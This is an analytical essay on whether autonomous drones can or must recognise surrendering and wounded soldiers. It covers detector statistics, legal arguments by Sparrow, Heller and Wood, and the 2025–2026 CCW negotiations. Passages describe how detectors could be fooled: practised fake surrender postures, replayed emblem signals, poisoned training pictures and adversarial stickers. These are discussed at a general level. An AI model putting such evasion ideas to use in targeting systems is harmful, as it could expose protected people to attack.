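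Brief searches of recent research papers found no drone dataset of people surrendering or carrying white flags, although armies may have their own. Researchers have put more work into finding targets. For example, *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) covers detecting military objects in thermal and night-time conditions. The survey *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) describes one dataset under its military heading, with 7,449 pictures for training software to write captions.

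A useful test of surrender detection would need far more than seven clips. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of surrenders, researchers would have to show it 59 different surrenders without a single miss, because:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

They would need another 59 for night, and more for snow, smoke and each type of camera. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes the related point that reliability is not a simple measure that one can easily derive. A detector that recognises every white flag against dark soil may miss most of them against snow, so its average score would depend on how many snowy pictures the testers included.

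### Ten surrenders in a thousand encounters

*Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (Nardacci, 2026), an advocacy paper by the founder of the Human Flag Association, proposes that developers test surrender detectors for recall and precision. Recall is the share of real surrenders that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. A detector can have excellent recall and still give mostly false alarms, because few of the soldiers in view are surrendering.

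Imagine that armed drones encounter 1,000 enemy soldiers, of whom 10 are surrendering. The detector catches 95% of the real surrenders and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 soldiers:

real alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

precision = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) ≈ 16%

Of the 59 alarms, about five in six are false. Commanders would see drones turn away again and again from soldiers who then carried on fighting. They would rarely learn of the one surrender in 20 that the detector missed. Their experience would therefore encourage them to raise the threshold, so that the software stopped an attack only when it was very confident. In this illustration, a higher threshold makes the alarms much more trustworthy and the weapon much more dangerous to people who surrender:

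| Threshold | Surrenders caught | Surrenders missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | about 15 | 35% |
| High | 6 | 4 | about 5 | 55% |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one allows about 45 more attacks on lawful targets, but the drones also attack 3.5 more people who are surrendering. That is about 13 extra lawful attacks for each extra attack on a surrendering person. Precision more than triples, so a commander who looked only at that measure might think the detector had improved.

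Low precision is less of a problem than it sounds, because even at the low threshold the drones still attack 95% of the soldiers who are not surrendering. Precision also depends on how many soldiers are surrendering. If 300 of the 1,000 were, as might happen when an army collapses, the same detector would give 285 real alarms and 35 false ones, for a precision of 89%. If the army using the drones had raised the threshold after months of false alarms, the detector would miss 120 of the 300 surrendering soldiers instead of 15.

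When the drone has a radio link, asking a person to check the alarms is better than raising the threshold. At 20 seconds each, checking 59 alarms would take about 20 minutes. If the reviewer correctly judged 90% of both the real and the false alarms, the drones would spare 8.55 of the 10 people surrendering and wrongly spare about 5 fighters. With the high threshold, they would wrongly spare the same number of fighters but only 6 of the people surrendering. However, a reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the next alarm without looking properly.

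These calculations treat each encounter as one decision, but a camera produces many frames every second. During a 12-second approach at 10 frames a second, the detector would have 120 chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 5% of frames independently, it would stop almost every attack. Real frames resemble one another, so it would stop fewer than that, but developers would still need a rule such as requiring raised hands in most frames over two seconds. Two seconds is much of the time available when the drone can recognise a person's arms only in the last few seconds of its flight.

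### Faked, copied and hidden signs

The soldiers who shot the hostages in Shejaiya feared that a white flag was a trap. Software has no such fear, but Hinck and colleagues warn that fighters could work out which posture or way of moving the software treats as protected, then practise it. They would be more tempted to do this than to misuse a painted emblem, because a successful trick would stop the weapon automatically. Unlike a trick that fools a single soldier, a posture that fools one drone will probably fool every drone with the same software until the developers change the software.

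Scholz and Galliott answer that using a false red cross to avoid attack would be perfidy, a treacherous abuse of protection forbidden by Article 37 of the Protocol. But Article 37 covers only deception used to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the emblem more generally, but a soldier who pretends to surrender only to escape an attack might not break either rule. Devitt and colleagues recommend new legal restrictions on deliberately triggering protection without being entitled to it.

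Scholz and Galliott suggest comparing suspicious emblems with Red Cross records. Devitt and colleagues add that a good detector would flag a red cross on a tank as a contradiction. But that rule is dangerous because a genuine medical vehicle can look very much like a fighting one, as the German researchers' example of armoured ambulances shows. If a detector treated armour as proof of fraud, the emblem would not protect medics where they need it most.

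Certificates make an electronic emblem harder to forge, but an enemy could record a hospital's signal and replay it from a tank. Checking the signal's position against a database would expose the copy if the tank was somewhere else. An ambulance has no fixed position, so it would need another method, such as the standard one in which the weapon sends a random number and the ambulance replies with a signature that only its secret key can produce. A recorded reply would be useless because the number changes each time. An enemy who captured the ambulance could still use its key until the issuing body cancelled it, and a drone out of contact with its base would not receive the cancellation.

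Enemies could also hide genuine signs by jamming a hospital's radar signal, and mud or smoke can accidentally cover a painted cross. An attacker could contaminate the training pictures so that the software learns to ignore certain emblems. Markings that look like ordinary wear may also stop software from recognising an emblem. In 2017, researchers altered stop signs in this way, and an image classifier labelled every one of them as a 45 mph speed limit. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, reply that another team tested detectors on the same signs and found no errors. They say the first team had cropped the pictures by hand, so its software never had to find the sign. However, Kevin Eykholt and several of the original researchers showed in 2018 that posters and stickers could hide stop signs from a standard detector in most frames of their test videos.

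These failures expose protected people to attack, unlike false surrenders. A weapon must not treat a missing signal as permission to attack, because a hospital may have lost its electricity and a village clinic may never have received a transmitter. If armies came to expect an electronic reply from every genuine hospital, the emblem could make the poorest hospitals more vulnerable than they are now.

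An active signal also reveals the hospital's location, which helps only if the attacker wants to spare it. Devitt and colleagues cite evidence that Russia and Syria deliberately attacked medical facilities, and such an attacker could use the signal to find targets. Hinck and colleagues admit that an army could program its weapons to ignore the emblem. In the 2023 version, they add that it could switch off recognition and blame a software failure. Devitt and colleagues also suggest a surrender beacon, but a soldier's own side could detect the signal and attack him. Russian drones have apparently killed Russians who were surrendering.

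### What a false protection costs

A soldier who wrongly accepts a surrender may die. A drone that does the same may lose nothing but a chance to attack, so it seems reasonable to make the drone much more cautious about firing. Decision theory offers a simple way to express this. Let *p* be the probability that the person is really surrendering, *M* the harm of killing someone who is, and *F* the harm of sparing someone who is not. Holding fire causes less expected harm when:

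*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

For a soldier at close range, *F* could be another human life, perhaps the soldier's own. If *F* equals *M*, holding fire is better only when the surrender is more likely than not to be real. For an unmanned drone with no friendly troops nearby, *F* might be one-fiftieth of *M*, and holding fire is better whenever *p* is above about 2%. The low-threshold detector's alarms are real 16% of the time. They would therefore be too unreliable for the soldier but easily good enough for the drone. (The law does not let an attacker trade a surrendering soldier's life against a military advantage, so the formula describes what a sensible designer would want, not what is legal.)

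The reply is persuasive when the drone is attacking infantry who pose no immediate threat, but less so when the target is dangerous. A tank that escapes by displaying a false emblem may kill soldiers an hour later, and *F* then includes their deaths. Hinck and colleagues point out that even a pause for human review gives the target time to defend itself and perhaps destroy the weapon. A large missile may also cost far more than a small drone.

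A detector that worked would encourage more fighters to fake surrender. If 100 of the 990 fighters in the earlier example learned to do so, and the detector accepted 95 of them, false alarms would rise from about 50 to 140. Only about 6% of alarms would then be real. That is still above the formula's 2% threshold for holding fire, but one in seven lawful targets would now escape. An army under pressure might well switch the detector off, and people who really wanted to surrender would lose its protection.

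Faking a surrender is less useful than faking an emblem, though. A fake red cross can protect a truck while it carries ammunition, but a man with both hands in the air cannot fire a rifle, and the ruse protects him only while he keeps them up. A drone with enough battery can stay overhead and force him to either keep his hands up or give up the ruse, and its owner loses little by waiting. An FPV drone with two minutes of battery left cannot wait, so its designer has to decide in advance whether it should attack him or crash into an empty field.

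## Whether a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may be used

Surrender detectors remain unproven, but armies have apparently already tried weapons that choose their own targets. No treaty specifically addresses whether an army may use such a weapon if it cannot recognise surrender. The law places the duty to recognise surrender on the attacker rather than the weapon, so a bullet does not have to be able to detect it. Much of the disagreement among philosophers and lawyers is about whether to treat an autonomous weapon like the bullet or like the soldier who fires it.

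### Sparrow's four ways round the problem

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thought that robots could already tell a tank from a civilian truck but might struggle for years or even decades to recognise surrender. A program has to detect what people are doing as well as what they are, and the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow therefore sees recognising surrender as recognising an intention. A surrendering soldier intends to stop fighting, intends the enemy to notice, and intends the signal to be so clear that missing it would be unreasonable.

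Sparrow leaves open how reliable a robot would have to be. People who judge weapons by their consequences should be satisfied once robots recognise surrender as often as soldiers actually do, because replacing the soldiers would then cause no extra deaths. People who think a surrendering soldier has a right to careful treatment should expect robots to do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort. Sparrow also thinks one could argue for near-perfect accuracy, since machines do not share the fixed limits of human eyes and brains.

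He then considers four policies that might make up for a weapon's inability to recognise surrender. One is to require a person to approve every attack. If approval were needed only when the program's confidence was low, the weapon would attack without approval whenever the program was wrong but its confidence was high. But armies want autonomous weapons largely for places where jamming cuts the radio link, and for fights too fast for human decisions. A weapon that always needs approval also isn't autonomous under the usual definition. These are sacrifices the policy requires rather than flaws in it, and Ukraine's defence ministry accepts them, at least on paper.

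Armies could instead restrict what the weapon attacks or what it fires. If it attacked only unmanned machines, there would be nobody to surrender, but it would have few uses. A robotic tank may also look just like one with a crew. If it attacked only people who were firing at that moment, it would never hit anyone who had surrendered. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when it came near, which they may lawfully do. Sparrow admits that stopping enemy fire this way would be valuable, but the weapon could not attack troops who were moving or waiting in position. Aiming only at equipment, or using "non-lethal" ammunition, would reduce the danger but not remove it. A shot that disables a tank's gun may kill the crew, and a rubber bullet can kill someone it hits in the temple.

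Another possibility is a surrender beacon, a radio transmitter that a unit switches on to give up. Sparrow can imagine aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles carrying one, but not every infantryman, let alone every militia fighter. The weapon could rely on beacons only if soldiers without one remained lawful targets, since otherwise it would still have to recognise raised hands. Under that rule, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to the machine. Sparrow thinks an army might reasonably reply that no signal is certain to get through. Even so, few armies would want to issue their soldiers with a device for giving up.

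Sparrow thinks the most promising policy is to confine autonomous weapons to fighting in which surrender is rare or easy to detect. Tank crews who surrender typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle. A surrendering submarine surfaces and flies a white flag while its crew comes on deck. A machine might learn to recognise these signs. The American CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at submerged enemy submarines, was very unlikely to attack one that had surrendered. But this policy rules out autonomous attacks on infantry in cities and jungles, where he thinks surrender is hardest to recognise.

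### Tight and long leashes

For an army that rejects these restrictions, Sparrow's answer depends on how much can change between launch and impact. A weapon on a "tight leash" arrives quickly and chooses among a few targets that somebody is watching at launch and can check for signs of surrender. Sparrow compares it to a torpedo, which may run for up to 40 minutes. If the enemy ship surrenders in that time, he considers the sinking a tragedy but thinks the person who fired did nothing wrong.

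A weapon on a "long leash" searches for targets that no human has looked at. Sparrow's example is a robotic submarine that hunts all military shipping in a wide area. The test near Bakhmut, in which drones reportedly attacked whatever their software found, would also fit this description.

Some invented figures show how much the leash matters. Imagine that one soldier in 1,000 surrenders in any given hour, and then waits two hours in the open before anyone takes him prisoner. An operator sees a soldier who is still fighting and launches a drone that arrives 30 seconds later. The chance that the soldier surrenders during the flight is:

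(1 ÷ 1,000) × (30 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 1 in 120,000

If the drone instead searches a large area and attacks a soldier at random, it may find one who surrendered before it arrived. The share of soldiers who are waiting for capture at any moment is about:

(1 ÷ 1,000 per hour) × 2 hours = 1 in 500

The risk per attack is 240 times higher. It eventually stops rising as the search gets longer because, as Sparrow notes, captors take prisoners away. But soldiers who surrender come out into the open, while those still fighting stay under cover. If the drone is ten times as likely to find soldiers in the open, about one in 50 of the people it attacks will be surrendering.

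One defence of the long leash is that a commander may accept a low enough risk of attacking people who are surrendering, just as commanders accept other risks. Sparrow doubts this for two reasons. First, the duty to take precautions may be owed to the particular person under attack, and a forecast that few people will be surrendering does not establish whether that person is. Second, using the weapon may violate the ban on "no quarter", the rule in Article 40 of Additional Protocol I against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

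The second doubt is whether an army must safeguard the chance to surrender or merely avoid denying it on purpose. An attacker does not have to offer the enemy that chance before firing, which supports the narrower reading, so a single launch is unlikely to break the rule. But if an army guards a stretch of front for weeks with only drones that cannot recognise surrender, its commanders know that nobody there can surrender. They may wish the drones could do better, but in practice their conduct is hard to tell apart from a policy of leaving no survivors. Sparrow remained undecided about the long leash.

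### A wounded soldier facing a machine

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Steven Umbrello and Nathan Wood argue that whether a person is hors de combat, or out of the fight, depends on what each side can do to the other. They imagine tanks crossing a desert and meeting infantry who have rifles but no radio. The infantry are healthy and armed and have not surrendered, but they are hors de combat, Umbrello and Wood argue, because they cannot harm the tanks. If the tanks were escorting soldiers on foot, the same infantry could kill some of those soldiers and would be lawful targets.

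They apply this to an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, which passes over enemy troops on its way to another target. If the drone is alone and the troops cannot reach it, it should not attack them. If it is protecting commandos on the ground nearby, it may. On this view, a machine must spare more people when it is harder to damage.

A wounded soldier makes a good test. He has a bullet through his thigh and cannot walk, but he is conscious and has a loaded rifle beside him. He is not firing and has not signalled surrender. Only the attacker differs between the rows:

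| Attacker | What his rifle could do | Usual reading of the law | Umbrello and Wood's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry on foot | Kill them | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Small drone with no troops nearby | Bring it down | Lawful target | Lawful target |
| Armoured robot with no troops nearby | Nothing | Lawful target | Hors de combat |
| Armoured robot escorting infantry | Kill the infantry | Lawful target | Lawful target |

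The two approaches differ only over the armoured robot on its own. The law protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, but here the robot's armour, rather than the wound, makes the rifle useless. Umbrello and Wood therefore rely on a different part of Article 41, which protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". Most governments would probably reject their reading, because it could also protect healthy infantry from any bomber that flew too high for them to hit. Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree about the infantry in the desert.

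Wood has since questioned part of the argument's basis. In a footnote to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), he calls it "arguably incorrect" to treat every defenceless enemy as hors de combat, because someone who is neither captured nor incapacitated can still choose to fight. This view is hard to reconcile with the desert example, in which the infantry can choose to fight but cannot achieve anything by fighting.

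The approach would also be difficult to program. The robot would need to determine whether friendly troops or civilians were within range of the man's rifle, and whether he had a radio to call in artillery. If he fired a useless shot at its armour, he would commit a hostile act and could lose his protection, although he would be no more dangerous than before. Umbrello and Wood conclude that no single rule can cover all situations, and that commanders must be able to update a weapon's instructions as the fighting changes. A drone without a radio link cannot receive those updates.

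The approach contains a sensible idea, even if it does not correctly describe the law. A robot that the wounded man cannot harm has time to wait, or to play a message telling him to throw away his rifle. The best excuse for shooting too soon, fear for one's own life, does not apply. But a weapon that attacks every human figure its software detects would not wait or warn him. It would fire in all four cases in the table, and also if the man were unconscious, when everyone agrees that he is protected.

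### Whether people do any better

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics compare real machines with ideal soldiers, although real soldiers are often tired, frightened or biased. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he also disputes Sparrow's claim that surrender requires the attacker to recognise an intention, because the law is concerned with what a soldier does. Someone who secretly wants to give up but keeps his rifle is a lawful target, while someone who puts down his weapon and raises his hands is protected even if the enemy suspects a trick. On this view, recognising surrender only requires detecting a few visible actions.

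Sparrow thinks that a weapon must also tell real surrenders from false ones, or enemies will fool it repeatedly. Heller replies that soldiers are bad at this too, since nobody would still fake surrender if it never worked. A machine has no instinct for self-preservation, so it could wait to see whether someone who appears to be surrendering reaches for a weapon. Sparrow thinks soldiers may sometimes attack people whose surrender they reasonably believe to be false, whereas Heller thinks they must wait for a hostile act. Heller's view fits Article 41 better, because the article removes protection for hostile acts and attempts to escape, not for arousing suspicion.

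Sparrow also describes a complication that waiting does not solve. A soldier may surrender to a drone knowing that it cannot take him prisoner. Sparrow thinks that if nobody comes for the soldier within a reasonable time, he may rejoin the fight without having deceived anyone. The enemy might then start to see every surrender to a drone as a trick.

Heller answers most of Sparrow's worry about reading minds. The shooting of the hostages in Shejaiya, where the marksman apparently saw the white flag and fired anyway, supports Heller's low opinion of human judgement. But there is no complete list of the actions that signal surrender. The Red Cross commentary that Heller quotes prefaces its examples with "in general", and Russian soldiers near Kharkiv surrendered to robots by holding up a written sign. A detector trained only on raised hands and white flags could easily have missed that sign.

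Heller's evidence that machines can perform as well as people also comes from a task unlike targeting. He cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothes, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. A muddy soldier in a blurred drone image is much harder to identify than clothing in a product photograph.

Heller mainly defends what machines will eventually be able to do. His standard is that an autonomous weapon should comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. If soldiers miss 30% of surrenders, a weapon whose detector misses 20% would meet this part of the standard. A weapon with no detector misses all of them, so by the same standard it would be acceptable only where surrender was very unlikely or where somebody had just checked for it.

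### Bombs, shells and mines

The best defence of using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender is Wood's argument, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, that the law binds attackers and not their equipment. A grenade cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier, yet soldiers may use grenades lawfully. A weapon's limitations therefore restrict where and how an army may use it but do not make it illegal.

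He applies the same reasoning to the wounded. The law expects more of infantry clearing a trench, who can see severe injuries and hear people screaming, than of pilots and gunners, who usually can't. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, a principle known as the Rendulic Rule after a German general tried at Nuremberg. How much an autonomous weapon should be able to recognise would similarly depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

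Wood's main example is an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. A bomb would kill everyone. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers, as well as three to five of the civilians because it would mistake their mops for rifles. Wood argues that if the expected military advantage justifies the bomb, it must also justify the drone. The attacker might even be obliged to use the drone because fewer civilians would die.

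This is convincing for the civilians, but the soldiers are in a different position. The bomb kills them all at once, so nobody has time to surrender after the attack begins. The drone has to go from room to room, so soldiers at the far end of the building hear the shots, and some may drop their weapons and raise their hands before it reaches them. Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier inside, which would include those who had surrendered.

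The bomb would have killed these soldiers anyway, but that does not justify attacking them after they surrender. Infantry who stormed the building instead could not shoot their prisoners for that reason. The rule of proportionality, which Wood relies on for the civilians, does not justify it either, because it compares expected civilian losses with military advantage and does not cover soldiers who have surrendered. The ban on attacking them has no exception for especially useful attacks.

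Wood could reply that the commander is attacking the headquarters and not each person in it, since a machine only "executes processes" and cannot attack anyone. Sparrow's paper suggests an answer. If the weapon is a tool, launching it is an attack on everything it might strike, including people with their hands up. If the machine attacks each person, nobody has checked whether that person is surrendering. Wood also writes that "combatants (or combat systems)" must be able to recognise and respond to surrender, which is stricter than his later conclusion that armies may sometimes use highly limited systems for critical missions.

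The comparison with artillery is fair for a drone that a pilot locks onto a fighter a few seconds before impact, but not for one that searches for people for an hour without a radio link. A gunner fires at a position because there is reason to think that enemy fighters are there, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. Anyone who surrenders in that time is hit because he is near the fighters, not because a sensor has picked him out. Umbrello and Wood likewise note that people who are hors de combat may lawfully be harmed if they are close to a battle and nobody has made them the object of attack. Gunners must also stop if an observer reports that the enemy is surrendering.

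An attacker's duty probably changes when its weapon picks out individuals. If a drone finds, follows and dives on a man, he is plainly the object of the attack, whereas a shell may hit him only because of where he is standing. Because the drone has sensors and can change course, its makers could try to make it detect raised hands and turn away. Under Article 41, what an attacker should have recognised depends partly on its equipment, so an army that fits its drones with software to find people will struggle to argue that it could not have considered what those people might be doing.

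The drone remains at least as lawful as a shell when an army uses it in the same way, against a position that someone has just observed. The stricter duty applies when the army uses the drone to look for individual people to kill, which a shell cannot do. This distinction addresses the possible objection that the duty penalises armies for using more capable weapons and gives them a reason to go back to shells.

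Mines resemble long-leash weapons more closely. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon even includes landmines. A mine cannot detect a white flag, and it may explode years after anyone last checked the area. States have responded by restricting some mines and allowing others. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, but not those designed for vehicles. A 1907 treaty bans free-floating contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour.

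Sparrow does not think this history settles the question, since supporters of autonomous weapons can point to the mines that remain legal. But it shows that many states have been stricter about weapons that people set off than about those that vehicles set off. A mine is also less dangerous than a hunting drone in one respect, because a soldier near a mine can stand still without setting it off and raise his hands to surrender to nearby troops, while standing still would not protect him from a drone.

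### The Red Cross's proposed ban

To settle the matter, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on any autonomous weapon that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person would trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. The wording about triggers is almost the same as the Ottawa Convention's for anti-personnel mines. The ICRC would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships. This would rule out objects that are military only through their use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed, which may have gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes.

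The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentions the risk to civilians and to wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, and warns that such attacks could violate the rule against denying quarter. It also fears that police forces would use the weapons outside war and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

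For soldiers on foot, the ban would avoid the problem of recognition. They would not need to know which gesture a program had learned, and someone lying unconscious would be as safe as someone waving a flag. The ban would help people in vehicles less. A weapon that detects only tanks might still attack one whose crew is standing on top to surrender, or an armoured ambulance of the same model. The designers would still have to teach it the signs that Sparrow describes, or a person would have to check for them.

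The ban would also cover a weapon that recognised surrender better than any soldier. Anyone who accepts Heller's standard would find this hard to justify, because people might die whom the weapon would have spared. The ICRC's worries about police and armed groups do not depend on how well the weapon works, so they would still support a ban. But they are less specific to surrender, and one could make similar arguments against many other weapons.

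The main alternative, which Wood broadly supports, is to judge each use separately and limit the type of target, the area and the time. Such limits protect civilians well, because a commander can often choose an area without any. But wherever there are enemy soldiers, some may be surrendering or wounded. In the earlier example, where one soldier in 500 was waiting for capture, a commander who cut the number of attacks from 100 to ten would kill fewer surrendering soldiers, but each attack would carry the same risk.

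Strict enough limits can still protect people who surrender. An army could let a weapon attack a person only within, say, a minute of an operator looking at that person and seeing no sign of surrender. This would remove most of the risk without a complete ban. A limit of several hours would give them very little protection. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear, and the main question is whether governments would agree to time limits so short that the weapon could no longer search for people to attack.

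### The UN experts' text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) drew up elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would forbid attacks on civilians with lethal autonomous weapons, but it does not mention surrender, the wounded or people hors de combat.

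The draft protects such people only indirectly. It says that armies may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of war, and it prohibits weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance" with that law. The first rule repeats an existing duty without explaining how it applies to a weapon that cannot recognise surrender. Almost any weapon would satisfy the second rule, since an army could lawfully use even a drone that cannot recognise surrender to attack an unmanned radar station.

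The draft also asks states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. One clause would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". This might have excluded attacks on people, although the clause's stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians. According to the ICRC, the experts' draft of July 2026 no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, and did not ban targeting people. The ICRC still urged governments to adopt it as a starting point for a treaty, because it required human judgement and control, realistic testing and adequately reliable target selection.

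On 3 September 2026, the group's chair presented a further revision. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he did not link any of the main changes to surrender or the wounded. He had deleted a paragraph that some delegations thought sounded too much like a treaty. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. France and Portugal stressed that the group was not negotiating a treaty. The group was due to continue discussing the paragraphs on human control that evening.

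The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. A later United Nations transcript describes the result as a set of elements that does not prejudge what kind of agreement might follow. Lundgren and Wood report that the experts also agreed on a definition covering systems that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes death, without an operator intervening. Lundgren and Wood consider this definition too broad, because a system built to destroy only equipment can also kill people, for example with falling debris.

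### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting negotiations on rules to keep machines from killing without human control. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

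Russia obstructed the UN talks more than the United States did, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both countries want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons, and that campaigners accused both of blocking stronger language.

After a final session that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not settle whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to a Reuters report in The News International.

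The decision does not change existing law, and under the consensus rule the United States or Russia could block the Red Cross's proposed ban, or any binding limit on how long a weapon may search for people. Some observers and former military officials therefore want governments to consider negotiating elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s, after talks under the CCW had produced only restrictions, and their negotiations led to the Ottawa Convention. The United States and Russia never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its rules on surrender would not bind them.
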